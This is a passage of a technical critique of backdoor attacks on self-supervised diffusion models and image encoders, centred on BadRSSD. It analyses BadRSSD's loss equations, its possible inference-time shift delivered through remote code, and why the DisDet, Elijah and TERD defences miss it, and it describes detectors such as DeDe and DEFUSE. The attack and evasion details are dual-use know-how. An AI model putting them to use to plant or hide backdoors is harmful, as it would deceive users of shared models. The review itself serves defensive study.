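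This freedom makes a backdoor harder to check for, because a defender cannot take a vector from one encoder and look up its correct value in another. It does not create a backdoor by itself, because rotating the feature space moves the features of clean and triggered dog images in the same way, and a classifier trained on the rotated features works as before. Relations between vectors are more informative than individual vectors, and DECREE uses them to search for triggers. Defenders can also use public models to interpret the features, as DEFUSE does.

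Representations have no correct value to check against, which helps BadEncoder avoid detection more than it helps BadRSSD. BadEncoder's victims receive only vectors, while RSSD reconstructs the input image. Someone who gives it a photograph with a grey box in the corner and gets back a cartoon girl can see that something is wrong by comparing the two images.

As with BadEncoder, a backdoor in a diffusion model's features can affect many later tasks. Xiang and colleagues froze a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and used its features to classify images from CIFAR-10 (84.3% accuracy) and Tiny-ImageNet (66.3%). A backdoor in those features could have affected both classifiers.

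How far a backdoor spreads depends on which layer each user takes features from. Changing the weights of one layer cannot affect the features of earlier layers, so a classifier that uses those earlier features would be unaffected. But an attacker who adds a term to the training loss usually changes more than one layer. When Wang and He applied their dispersive loss to only the third of twelve blocks of layers, the feature vectors became longer in all twelve.

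## How BadRSSD attacks a self-supervised diffusion model

BadRSSD starts from a trained copy of RSSD, the model that combines l-DAE with the dispersive loss. The attacker trains it further so that it turns any picture containing the trigger into one fixed target picture. Wang and colleagues use an orange hat as the target for the small CIFAR pictures and a cartoon girl for faces and ImageNet photographs. They present this as an attack on the model's representation. Read literally, though, their equations put the target into the network's input instead of training the network to respond to the trigger. If their code does this, part of the backdoor lies outside the model's weights.

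### What the attacker controls

As with BadEncoder, the attacker publishes a backdoored model for others to download. The attacker starts with a pretrained RSSD model and a set of unlabelled pictures, and has full control over the training, but has no access to the user's data or "evaluation pipeline" after publication. Most experiments poison 5% of the pictures and train for 100 more epochs.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the attack counts as successful if FID on ordinary pictures and the mean squared error (MSE) between triggered outputs and the target meet set thresholds. In the later conference version, Wang and colleagues also require a high enough attack success rate (ASR). Neither version gives the thresholds, so readers cannot use either definition to judge a particular result.

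### From a corner patch to the target's coordinates

During training, the program processes each poisoned picture in five steps:

1. It adds the trigger, a square 16 or 4 pixels wide, to the lower right corner. In a 256 × 256 picture, the larger square covers 0.4% of the area.
2. It divides the picture into patches and converts each one into 48 PCA coordinates, $Z_0^P$.
3. It shifts these coordinates to those of the target's patch in the same position, $Z_0^T$.
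4. It adds noise to the shifted coordinates and converts them back into pixels.
5. The VAE compresses the resulting picture, the denoiser estimates a clean version, and the VAE expands this into the output.

Clean pictures skip the first and third steps. Wang and colleagues call the third step, the alignment, the core of the attack:

$$\Delta z = Z_0^T - Z_0^P, \qquad Z_0^a = Z_0^P + \Delta z = Z_0^T$$

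Here $Z_0^a$ are the coordinates after alignment. The shift $\Delta z$ is the difference between a picture and the target, so it is different for every picture. It replaces the coordinates of all 256 patches, even when the trigger fills only one.

The shift affects the whole picture, and it has to replace 12,288 coordinates to turn a photograph of a face into a cartoon girl. Wang and colleagues therefore understate its size when they compare the effective trigger to a small disturbance spread over the whole picture to explain why one defence fails.

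Wang and colleagues present the alignment as simpler than earlier attacks on diffusion models, which alter the noising process. BadDiffusion's trigger is still present in the noise at the last step. BadRSSD adds ordinary noise, so its target fades like a clean picture as the noise increases, and pure noise contains no trace of it. The attack therefore requires a user to supply a picture and a program to start from that picture. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the picture enters their sampling procedure, which removes noise in 20 steps.

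### The three losses

Clean pictures keep RSSD's ordinary training objective. For poisoned pictures, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{poisoned}} = 2.0\,L_{\text{PCA-TR}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{img}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{disp}}$$

The first loss compares the aligned coordinates with the target's:

$$L_{\text{PCA-TR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\lambda_t \sum_{j=1}^{768} w_j \big(Z^a_{0,j} - Z^T_{0,j}\big)^2 + 0.5\,\big\lVert Z^a_t - Z^T_t \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

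The weights $\lambda_t$ and $w_j$ are the same as in l-DAE's loss. The sum, which Wang and colleagues call static alignment, compares the coordinates before the program adds noise, and the trajectory term compares them at noise step $t$. Wang and colleagues use both to keep a poisoned picture matched to the target throughout the noising process.

The second loss compares the finished picture $\hat{x}^a_0$ with the target picture $x^T_0$, pixel by pixel:

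$$L_{\text{img}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert x^T_0 - \hat{x}^a_0 \big\rVert^2$$

Its purpose is to get the details right, since 48 coordinates per patch describe the target only roughly.

Wang and colleagues keep the dispersive loss for poisoned pictures because they expect evenly spread features to make the attack harder to detect. This aim makes sense because several detectors catch BadEncoder by the tight cluster its triggered pictures form.

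It is less clear that the loss can achieve this here. After alignment, all the poisoned pictures are noisy copies of one target, so the loss can separate them only by their noise or their noise step. With 5% poison and batches of 32 pictures, a batch also contains only 1.6 poisoned pictures on average, and about half of all batches contain at most one, which leaves the loss nothing to separate. The loss would do more if the program computed it over clean and poisoned pictures together, but Wang and colleagues do not say whether it does.

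### A patch with two pixels

A two-pixel patch can illustrate the alignment. Suppose PCA keeps only the direction $V = (1, 0)$, so a patch's only PCA coordinate is its first pixel value. The poisoned patch is (3, 5) and the target's patch is (7, 1).

| Step | Poisoned patch | Target's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | (3, 5) | (7, 1) |
| PCA coordinate | 3 | 7 |
| Shift | +4 | none |
| Coordinate after the shift | 7 | 7 |
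| Converted back to pixels | (7, 0) | (7, 0) |

The denoiser receives (7, 0) plus noise, which contains no information about the poisoned patch. PCA discarded the 5, and the shift replaced the 3 with 7. A poisoned patch of (−2, 9) would get a shift of +9 and also end up as (7, 0). The same happens in every other patch, including the one with the trigger, so the denoiser never receives the trigger during training.

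Noise does not bring the lost information back. If the program multiplies the coordinate by 0.8 and adds 0.6 times a random value of 0.5, the result is 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 5.9, whatever the poisoned patch contained. (The VAE compresses the picture before the denoiser receives it, but it cannot restore what the picture no longer contains.)

In this arithmetic, the trigger only marks which pictures the program should shift. The same shift would turn an unmarked photograph into the target just as well.

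### Two terms that cannot train the network

The static alignment term compares the shifted coordinate with the target's. It is always 0 because the previous step set the two equal, as in the example, where it is (7 − 7)² = 0.

The trajectory term is also 0 if the program adds the same noise to both coordinates. If it draws the noise separately, the term is positive but random. With noise values of 0.5 and −0.2, the noisy coordinates are 5.9 and 5.48, and the squared difference is about 0.18. Changing the network would not alter this number, because the program computes both coordinates before the network receives any input.

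Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change with it. For the network's weights $\theta$, the first loss contributes nothing:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{PCA-TR}} = 0, \qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{poisoned}} = 1.5\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{img}} + 0.5\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{disp}}$$

The term would still be constant under slightly different readings of the method. The formula adds up 768 coordinates, although the program keeps only 48. If the program compared all 768 but shifted only the main ones, the minor coordinate in the example would contribute a constant 0.1 × (5 − 1)² = 1.6. A partial shift would also leave a constant. Halfway to the target, the coordinate would be 5 and the squared difference 4, though the denoiser would then receive some of the poisoned picture. The supplement sets the alignment strength to 1.0, which rules out a partial shift. Training the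 PCA directions along with the network would not help either, because the shift makes the coordinates equal in whatever directions the program uses.

The image loss is then the only term that links a poisoned picture to the target, and it compares finished pictures. The dispersive loss acts on learned features but doesn't include the target. Judged by its training objective, BadRSSD as published is therefore an output-level attack, even more clearly than BadDiffusion, whose loss never compares a finished picture with the target.

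### The shift at inference

This attack would not work if the shift happened only in training. The denoiser would learn to turn the compressed target into the target, but a user's patched photograph would reach it unshifted, and it would not have learned to treat such an input specially. However, Wang and colleagues write in the supplement that BadRSSD also "processes triggered inputs through PCA alignment during inference". If so, the program that runs the finished model would replace the user's picture with the compressed target before the denoiser receives it.

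Such a program has to store the target's coordinates and recognise which pictures carry the trigger, since the weights do neither. If it couldn't recognise the trigger, it would turn every picture into the target. Wang and colleagues describe no procedure for recognising the trigger. In an experiment, researchers know which pictures they have patched and could shift only those, but then a high success rate would not show that any part of the system had detected the patch.

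Changing the user's processing code goes beyond the usual definition of a backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoor attacker as having to change both the model and the input, whereas universal adversarial perturbations are patterns that cause errors in unmodified models. The paper also introduces an attack in which the attacker alters the code that computes the loss during training, but the resulting backdoor ends up in the model's weights.

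The shift also seems to conflict with the threat model, in which the attacker cannot access the user's evaluation pipeline. The two are compatible if "pipeline" means only the user's tests and the attacker supplies the processing code along with the weights. This is possible on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that model repositories can contain Python files that run automatically when a user loads the model with a setting that trusts remote code. RSSD's unusual PCA step makes this more plausible, because a user would probably need the publisher's code to run the model.

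But an attacker who can run code on the user's computer hardly needs a backdoored diffusion model. The program could return the cartoon girl whenever it found the trigger. It could also log keystrokes or steal data, which the same study lists as possible payloads. Such an attack would be closer to the ordinary malware already found on model-sharing sites than to a learned backdoor. A careful reader could find the stored target and the test for the trigger in the code, but could not read a learned association from a network's weights in the same way.

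The location of the backdoor also determines which countermeasures could work. If the shift is in the code, no scan of the weights could find it, and retraining the network would not remove it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrates similarly persistent backdoors, which are built into a network's structure and survive training from scratch on a new dataset. Unlike those backdoors, BadRSSD's shift would disappear once the user loaded the weights into a clean implementation of RSSD.

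### Would a clean model produce the target too?

A clean RSSD model learns to restore pictures from noisy, compressed versions. Given a noisy, compressed cartoon girl, it would naturally produce a cartoon girl. Chen and colleagues show that their model, l-DAE, can reconstruct ImageNet pictures outside its training set reasonably well, even under heavy noise. The noise settings in BadRSSD's supplement would make the task much easier. At the highest noise level, the example's coordinate of 7 becomes 6.97 plus a tenth of a random value, so the denoiser would mostly have to restore the detail that PCA had removed.

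On this reading, the results in the two-pixel example would depend on the weights and the shift as follows:

| Weights | Shift | Input before noise | Probable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no | (3, 0) | the user's patched picture |
| Clean | yes | (7, 0) | roughly the target |
| Backdoored | no | (3, 0) | the user's patched picture |
| Backdoored | yes | (7, 0) | the target, with more detail |

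The attacker's training could still affect the last row. The denoiser has to predict the target's second pixel value, 1, from (7, 0). A clean model would base its prediction on the patches in its training data, and one trained only on photographs of faces may do badly on a cartoon. The image loss trains the backdoored model on this particular target, so it can memorise the missing value. Memorising it changes the weights and can improve the copy of the target, but it is different from learning to respond to a trigger.

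Wang and colleagues' own test of the losses offers some evidence for this reading. They removed one loss at a time, with these results:

| Losses used for poisoned pictures | ASR | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 94.67% | 0.1209 |
| Without the PCA alignment loss | 62.18% | 0.3825 |
| Without the image loss | 82.15% | 0.2689 |

Without the image loss, nothing in the published objective trains the network to produce the target, yet it still did so 82% of the time. A shift at inference would explain this, because the input would already contain the target. It would also explain the larger error, since the network would not have been trained to restore the target's details.

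The other result conflicts with the equations. According to them, the loss contributes nothing to training, so removing it should change nothing, but the ASR fell by a third. Perhaps Wang and colleagues removed the shift together with the loss. The network would then have received the patched pictures and learned from the image loss alone to turn them into the target, which would be a real backdoor in the weights with an ASR of 62%. Alternatively, their program may compute a different loss from the one they published.

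The effect of the poisoning rate fits both readings, though it points more towards the weights. On CIFAR-10, the target appeared only partially with 5% poison and completely with 10% to 20%. Training clearly matters, because the rate would make little difference if the shift alone produced the target. But more poisoned pictures also train the network more to restore the compressed target.

A clean model that received the shift would be a better control. Wang and colleagues include a clean model in one comparison, on celebrity faces, where the error fell to 0.03 as the poisoned share rose from 0% to 50%. They do not say whether the clean model's inputs went through the alignment. If the inputs did, the clean model's larger error would be good evidence against the idea that a clean model does nearly as well.

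### A loss that would put the backdoor in the weights

The published formula may be a mistaken description of a program that works differently. The alignment loss has the same weights and the same sum over 768 directions as l-DAE's loss, which measures the error in the network's output. Wang and colleagues may have intended the same calculation with the target in place of the original picture:

$$\lambda_t \sum_{i=1}^{768} w_i\, r_i^2, \qquad r = V^\top\big(x^T_0 - \hat{x}^a_0\big)$$

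where $V$ now contains all 768 directions. The network would have to receive the poisoned picture without the shift. Suppose it begins by restoring the example patch to (3, 5). The errors are then 7 − 3 = 4 and 1 − 5 = −4, and the weighted sum is 16 + 1.6 = 17.6. An output of (7, 1) would lower it to 0. Because clean pictures must still come out unchanged, the network could satisfy both losses only by using the trigger to tell them apart. In a large picture, its attention layers would have to carry that information from the corner to every other patch.

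This would be an ordinary backdoor in the weights, and the user would need no special code, but it would not be a representation-level attack. Converting an error into all 768 PCA coordinates only rotates it, so with equal weights the sum of the squared coordinates would be the squared pixel error, which the image loss already measures. The PCA version differs only in giving less weight to fine detail.

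An attack on the learned representation would need a term like BadEncoder's, which compares the network's internal features for a triggered picture with those for a reference picture. Wang and colleagues do not include one, although it would be easy to compute because RSSD's program already extracts features from one of the denoiser's layers for the dispersive loss.

The conference version does not make clear which program Wang and colleagues ran. In it, they label the static and trajectory terms separately but keep the alignment step and the equations, and the supplement still places the alignment at inference. Neither version links to code. Running patched pictures through an ordinary RSSD program with the trained weights and no shift could show which program they used. If the target still appears, the weights contain a backdoor that responds to the patch.

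## What BadRSSD's experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested BadRSSD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity faces. They usually pretrained RSSD on one dataset, planted the backdoor with 5% of the pictures poisoned, and tested it on another dataset. Each result is an average over five runs. The results support the claim that the backdoored system, as they ran it, usually turns triggered pictures into something like the target and generates ordinary pictures about as well as before. There is much weaker evidence that BadRSSD beats earlier attacks, or that targeting a representation makes it harder to detect.

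### Results beside four earlier attacks

Wang and colleagues rebuilt four attacks on the same kind of network, with matching triggers and poisoning. Two of them, BadEncoder and the patch attack by Saha and colleagues, target encoders. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on clean pictures, then the attack success rate (ASR).

| Pretraining → test data | Clean model | BadEncoder | Saha's patch | BadRSSD |
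|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ → CelebA-HQ | 85.2% | 83.5%, 86.8% | 54.3%, 62.6% | 84.0%, 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 81.5%, 73.9% | 50.7%, 53.7% | 83.7%, 91.3% |
| ImageNet → CelebA-HQ | 85.6% | 74.6%, 76.4% | 48.8%, 52.5% | 84.9%, 94.7% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 73.6% | 70.3%, 78.9% | 46.6%, 55.7% | 72.1%, 86.8% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 68.6%, 80.2% | 49.5%, 57.2% | 71.9%, 87.1% |

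The other two, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, attack image generators. Here each cell gives the FID of ordinary pictures and then the mean squared error (MSE) between triggered pictures and the target. Lower is better for both.

| Pretraining → test data | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | BadRSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ → CelebA-HQ | 46.2, 0.212 | 47.1, 0.238 | 38.3, 0.163 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 42.9, 0.163 | 43.3, 0.173 | 36.1, 0.082 |
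| ImageNet → CelebA-HQ | 47.3, 0.173 | 50.1, 0.194 | 38.5, 0.121 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 53.8, 0.203 | 55.2, 0.227 | 40.2, 0.153 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 55.3, 0.224 | 57.4, 0.244 | 43.3, 0.182 |

BadRSSD outperforms the other attacks in every row of both tables, but some of the measures are hard to interpret. The supplement defines a backdoored model's accuracy as its accuracy on pictures *with* the trigger. The main text treats the same figure as evidence that the model still performs normally, which is the only reading that makes sense when the figure is compared with the clean model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy on CelebA-HQ without naming the classes.

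The success rates probably don't measure the same thing either. BadEncoder succeeds when a classifier outputs the target label. According to the supplement, BadRSSD succeeds when the generated picture's similarity to the target, measured by SSIM, exceeds a threshold. The 94.67% in the table's third row also appears in the defence tests, where Wang and colleagues use this SSIM definition. If the two figures are the same measurement, the table compares how often a classifier outputs the target label with how often a generated picture is similar enough to the target.

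### How similar is similar enough?

Wang and colleagues don't give the SSIM threshold, but their other results limit what it can be. When they trained BadRSSD without the image loss, 82.15% of triggered pictures counted as successes and the average SSIM was 0.658. If the successes all score above a threshold $\tau$ and the failures score at least 0, the average must be at least $0.8215\,\tau$, so

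$$\tau \le \frac{0.658}{0.8215} \approx 0.80$$

A picture with an SSIM of about 0.80, or perhaps much less, can therefore count as a success. For comparison, triggered pictures in BadDiffusion's original tests had an average SSIM of 1.00 with the hat target and a 20% poison rate.

The errors also suggest that many of BadRSSD's successes are rough copies. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.1209 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 0.35, roughly a third of the full range. The 5% of pictures that count as failures can't account for all of this error. Even if each had an MSE of 0.385, the score of a clean face generator against BadDiffusion's cat, the successes would still have an average MSE of about 0.106.

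The sample pictures fit this reading. Wang and colleagues say that at a 5% poisoning rate, the target is only partly present in the CIFAR-10 samples, yet they report an attack success rate of 87% to 91% on that dataset. Most triggered pictures evidently resemble the target, but the abstract's claim of "precise target generation" is too strong for the 5% rate used in the main comparison.

### Baselines that fall short of their own papers

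BadDiffusion performs far worse here than in most of its original tests. Its errors of 0.163 and 0.203 on CIFAR-10 are close to the 0.158 that Chou and colleagues measured for the grey box and hat after fine-tuning with 5% poison. When they trained a model from scratch for 400 epochs at the same rate, the attack was almost perfect, with an error of 0.000003. Wang and colleagues therefore compared BadRSSD with BadDiffusion at a poisoning rate where the fine-tuned version barely works. BadRSSD's own best error, 0.082, is more than ten times BadDiffusion's published error at 10% poison. This shows that the baseline was weak, though not that BadDiffusion is the better attack, because the networks differ.

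Poisoning more pictures didn't close the gap. On faces, BadRSSD's error fell to 0.03 when half the pictures were poisoned. Using a different target, Chou and colleagues reached 0.003 on faces with 20% poison and 0.00002 with 50%. When Wang and colleagues reran BadDiffusion, its ASR was still only 92.65% at 50% poison, whereas the original errors at that rate are so low that almost no attempts can have failed.

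The sampler may explain much of this. BadDiffusion nearly fails with fast samplers such as DPM-Solver, which Wang and colleagues use by default. They don't say which sampler they used for the baselines. VillanDiffusion would have been a fairer baseline, since it extends BadDiffusion to such samplers, but they cite it without testing it.

The encoder attacks also do worse in BadRSSD's experiments than in their original papers. BadEncoder's ASR was about 99% or higher on most of its original tasks, compared with 74% to 87% here. Saha's patch lowered accuracy by 23 to 37 percentage points here, though poisoning 0.5% of the data had not lowered it in Saha's own tests. Adapting these attacks from encoders to a diffusion model may have weakened them.

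Much of BadRSSD's advantage in FID probably comes from its dispersive loss, which Wang and He had already found improves ordinary generation. When Wang and colleagues removed this loss, FID on faces rose from 38.5 to 49.5, about the same as BadDiffusion's 47.3 and TrojDiff's 50.1. They do not say whether the baselines were trained with it. If they were not, the FID comparison mostly measures the benefit of dispersion, which a model without a backdoor would also get.

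### Poisoning rates and samplers

Comparing BadRSSD with a model trained on no poisoned pictures is a cleaner test of the damage to ordinary generation. On faces, FID was 37.9 without poison and 41.5 when half the pictures were poisoned. A higher FID is worse, although Wang and colleagues describe the 41.5 as a sign of superior image quality. The increase of 9.5% is small given how many pictures were poisoned, and at the usual 5% poisoning rate, FID was 38.5 in the main table. This supports their claim that the attack largely preserves normal generation, at least on average.

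The target image also appears sooner when more of the training data is poisoned. On ImageNet, it was only partly visible after 50 epochs at a poisoning rate of 5%, but stable after 40 epochs at 20% and after 20 epochs at 50%. Longer training improved both the target and ordinary images on all four network designs that Wang and colleagues tried. The largest, DiT-XL/2, did best, with an FID of 35.1 and an MSE of 0.113 after 400 epochs.

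The sampler makes a larger difference:

| Sampler | Steps | ASR | FID | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1,000 | 92.4% | 40.1 | 0.126 |
| DPM-Solver | 20 | 87.5% | 41.8 | 0.135 |
| Euler | 100 | 79.0% | 49.2 | 0.228 |
| DDIM | 50 | 72.2% | 52.4 | 0.251 |

Since the victim chooses the sampler, an attacker can't count on the rates in the main comparison. The sampler results are also hard to reconcile with that comparison. DPM-Solver is the default sampler, and the default data are ImageNet for pretraining and CelebA-HQ for the test. The main comparison gives an ASR of 94.67% for these datasets, but the sampler test gives 87.53% for DPM-Solver. The standard deviation between runs in the sampler test is 1.2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues may have used a different dataset or training length, but they mention neither.

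### The three defence tests

Wang and colleagues tested the defences DisDet, Elijah and TERD against BadRSSD and BadDiffusion. They measure DisDet's performance by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Before any defence, the ASR was 94.7% for BadRSSD and 71.0% for BadDiffusion, both at a 5% poisoning rate.

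| Defence | Measure | BadDiffusion | BadRSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisDet | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| DisDet | Triggered inputs caught at 1% false alarms | 87.1% | 8.7% |
| DisDet | ASR afterwards | 8.3% | 92.6% |
| Elijah | Detection rate, 5% poison | 82.1% | 5.1% |
| Elijah | Detection rate, 50% poison | 100% | 18.1% |
| Elijah | ASR afterwards, 5% poison | 4.0% | 93.7% |
| TERD | Triggered inputs caught | 85.1% | 6.7% |
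| TERD | Clean inputs passed | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| TERD | ASR afterwards | 8.1% | 92.4% |

These differences are large and appear to show that all three defences fail to detect BadRSSD. TERD flagged 6.7% of triggered inputs and 2.7% of clean ones, little better than flagging inputs at random.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor working through many PCA directions and denoising steps. They argue that this leaves no compact trigger for a search over pixels to recover and no small group of neurons for Elijah to remove. They also credit the dispersive loss with keeping clean and poisoned inputs statistically alike. They offer these explanations after the fact and report no measurement of where in the network, or at which steps, the backdoor acts.

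### Defences built for another trigger

A simpler explanation is that all three defences rely on the trigger shifting the starting noise, which BadRSSD's trigger does not do. Its trigger is a patch on a picture, and the noise that the program adds is ordinary. A search for a shift in the noise should therefore find nothing, whether the attack targets a representation, a finished picture or a label.

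DisDet illustrates the problem, because clean starting noise has a known distribution but photographs vary widely in their pixel values, as a beach and a night sky do. A small patch also hardly changes a picture's histogram. If a picture's values are spread evenly over DisDet's 50 bins, and a patch covering 1/256 of the picture moves that share of the values into one bin, the KL divergence between the two histograms is about 0.0004. This is far below the 0.016 threshold that Sui and colleagues used for noise on celebrity faces.

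The original DisDet test examines a model's inputs. If Wang and colleagues ran it the same way, the dispersive loss could not have caused its failure, because the loss changes the network's weights, which don't affect the statistics of the input. They may have tested something else, since their clean samples score 0.22 to 0.31 on average, while clean CIFAR-10 noise scores 0.031 in the original test.

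BadRSSD's trigger is a fixed patch in the lower right corner, which doesn't fit the paper's explanation for TERD's failure. BadRSSD says that TERD expects a fixed, localised pattern such as a patch, whereas its own attack acts like a faint disturbance across the whole picture. A search over patterns added to pictures has a compact solution to find if the weights respond to the patch, but none if they don't because the program inserts the target into the input instead.

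In that case, a scanner that classified the weights as clean would be correct. Wang and colleagues report no test of a clean model with the alignment step switched on, so their results cannot show whether the scanner missed the backdoor or never received it.

### Were these the published defences?

The supplement's description of Elijah differs from the original in important ways. It describes a search for a pattern that makes the model produce the target when added to an input. This requires knowing the target, but An and colleagues assume the defender doesn't know it. The supplement then describes removing the neurons that respond to the pattern, whereas Elijah retrains the model. Knowing the target should make the defender's task easier, so defeating this version could be more impressive than defeating the original, but it would be evidence about a different defence.

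It is also unclear what Elijah's detection rates measure. Elijah produces one result per model, so five runs could give only multiples of 20%. Wang and colleagues report a rate of 99.99% for BadDiffusion at 30% poison, which would require thousands of models. They presumably counted inputs or generated pictures instead. They also give no false alarm rate for Elijah, so a reader can't tell whether a detection rate of 5% to 18% is better than chance.

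Wang and colleagues test TERD at two values of a setting called $\eta$, which their supplement describes as a weight in the defender's search. But changing $\eta$ from 1 to 0.1 also lowers the attack success rate before the defence is applied, from 94.67% to 92.51%, which a defender's setting could not do. In the paper by Mo and colleagues, $\eta$ scales the attacker's trigger, which makes more sense here.

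The reported distances between the triggers TERD recovered and the true ones are also puzzling. Wang and colleagues report 0.18 for BadDiffusion and treat 0.82 for BadRSSD as a failure of TERD. By the formula they print, even 0.82 would be a much closer match than the 20.69 that Mo and colleagues measured for BadDiffusion when TERD detected it perfectly. Wang and colleagues probably averaged over pixels without saying so.

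In the experiments, 85.7% of BadRSSD's triggered inputs passed the DisDet test. If the defence had rejected the rest, at most 85.7% of all triggered inputs could have produced the target, but the table gives 92.6%. The supplement allows for cleaning flagged inputs instead of rejecting them, so perhaps the cleaning failed. Alternatively, Wang and colleagues may have calculated the 92.6% from only the inputs that passed.

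These problems make the exact rates unreliable and leave it unclear what a user who ran the published tools would find. They do not show that the defences would have caught BadRSSD.

### Is it the representation that hides the attack?

Evading these defences doesn't show that an attack works through a representation, because output-level attacks can evade them too. *UIBDiffusion* (2024) describes one that plants its backdoor with VillanDiffusion's method and uses a faint, unstructured pattern in the starting noise as its trigger. Elijah failed to detect it at every poisoning rate from 5% to 90%, and TERD detected none of its triggered noise. The attack still produced the target every time. Sui and colleagues had also trained a trigger that almost always evaded DisDet.

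*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) also finds that Elijah and TERD struggle with difficult triggers. It presents another defence, PureDiffusion, and reports that PureDiffusion detects backdoors that both Elijah and TERD miss. Wang and colleagues call the three defences they tested state of the art, but they did not test PureDiffusion, UFID or Diff-Cleanse, although they cite the last two.

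The experiment most relevant to the stealth claim would have needed little extra work. Wang and colleagues trained BadRSSD without the dispersive loss and found an ASR of 95.16%, slightly higher than with it. They could have run the defences on both versions and compared the detection rates. Instead, they measured only the quality of the pictures:

| Version | ASR | FID | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
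| All losses | 94.67% | 38.5 | 0.121 | 0.823 |
| Without the PCA alignment loss | 62.18% | 61.2 | 0.383 | 0.521 |
| Without the image loss | 82.15% | 48.7 | 0.269 | 0.658 |
| Without the dispersive loss | 95.16% | 49.5 | 0.179 | 0.768 |

The last row shows that dispersion improves ordinary images and makes the copies of the target more accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that dispersion is essential for stealth, but the table includes no measure of detection.

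### Feature-space detectors

Wang and colleagues did not test BadRSSD against detectors that inspect representations, the obvious defenses against an attack on representations. Two of these, Beatrix and DECREE, had caught BadEncoder, one of the paper's baselines. Beatrix looks for unusual feature vectors, and DECREE searches for a small patch that gives different pictures similar feature vectors.

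BadRSSD may be an easy case for such methods. If the alignment turns every triggered picture into a noisy copy of one target, the denoiser's features should be nearly the same for all of them, even with the dispersive loss. This prediction comes from the published equations and would need a test to confirm it. However, DRUPE shows that an attacker can sometimes remove the cluster that makes BadEncoder detectable.

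Either result of a DECREE-style search would be informative. If the weights respond to the corner patch, the search should be able to find a pattern covering about 0.4% of a 256 × 256 picture, far below DECREE's usual alarm threshold of 10%. If the search found no small pattern, it could be because the dispersive loss works, the search fails on large pictures, or the weights do not respond to the patch.

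The attack is conspicuous once someone uses the trigger, because different photographs all produce the same orange hat or cartoon girl. A user checking the model before anyone has triggered it would not see this. BadRSSD may well be hard for that user to detect, but these experiments don't show that it is harder to detect than an output-level attack with the same patch.

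## Detecting a backdoor by comparing an encoder with independent models

DRUPE removes the traces that made BadEncoder detectable, but it still has to give a photo of a dog with a trigger patch the representation of a truck. A targeted attack on an encoder depends on this mismatch between a picture and its representation. The attacker can make the false representation look like an ordinary truck's, but can't remove the mismatch without ending the attack. Several recent defences therefore check whether a representation fits its picture, usually using a second model that the defender trusts.

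The defender can't compare two unrelated encoders number by number, because a feature vector has no correct value outside the encoder that produced it. Chen and Zhu could compare vectors directly when they measured drift in text encoders because they had a clean copy of the same encoder. Without a clean copy, the defender needs another way to relate the vectors. DEFUSE turns the suspect vector back into a picture, while the Platonic Representation Defense learns which vectors from different encoders correspond. *VISTA* (2026) applies a related idea to models that process both pictures and text, comparing how several of them treat the same visual concepts.

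### DeDe redraws the picture

Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, trained a network to run the suspect encoder backwards. This decoder receives the encoder's vector and a few visible pieces of the picture, about a tenth of it, and has to redraw the whole. The pieces supply colours and textures that the vector leaves out. During testing the decoder receives only about 1% of the picture, so it has to rely on the vector. The defender then measures the error

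$$\ell(x) = \big\lVert x - h\big(f(x),\, \text{visible pieces of } x\big) \big\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the suspect encoder and $h$ the decoder. An error more than 1.5 times the average in training raises an alarm. If a triggered cat has an airplane's vector, Hou and colleagues expect a cat-coloured airplane or nonsense. Their examples are less vivid. For one attack on CLIP, the redrawn pictures resemble the originals but lack pixels in a grid pattern, which is enough to raise the error.

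In the DeDe paper's tests, DeDe's AUROC was 0.98 for BadEncoder, almost 1.00 for DRUPE and 0.91 for CTRL. It was 1.00 for CLIP Backdoor, which poisons pairs of pictures and captions, and 0.93 for BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger for CLIP. The decoder can be trained on a different dataset from the encoder's, but the AUROC for BadCLIP then fell to 0.80.

Other teams got much worse results from DeDe. Huang and colleagues, who developed BackdoorIDS, found that it caught 89% of BadEncoder's triggered pictures but only 70% of DRUPE's. Against BadVision, an attack on the image encoder of the chatbot-like model LLaVA-1.5, it caught 7% of triggered pictures and flagged 30% of clean ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Chen and colleagues also found it weak in a comparison with DEFUSE. They attribute this to their larger pictures, which were 224 pixels wide, but Hou and colleagues used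 pictures of that size in their successful CLIP tests, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Chen and colleagues' other objection is more convincing. If the decoder can fill in the rest of the image from the visible pieces, it can do so without using the suspect vector, and the reconstruction no longer shows the mismatch. In their test on small pictures of traffic signs, with a trigger 4 pixels wide, the reconstructions closely resembled the originals and DeDe's AUROC dropped to 0.82, though the attack still worked 96% of the time.

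### DEFUSE compares meanings instead of pixels

DEFUSE gives its decoder no visible pieces of the image. The image generator SDXL fills in the missing details using what it learned about photographs in its original training. A small learned layer converts the suspect encoder's vector into four vectors that replace the text prompt. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune the generator's cross-attention layers on clean photographs, so that the vector for a photograph of a dog produces a picture of a dog.

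The new dog will differ from the original in pose, background and probably breed. The defender therefore compares the two pictures through a reference encoder $\phi$, by default DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels:

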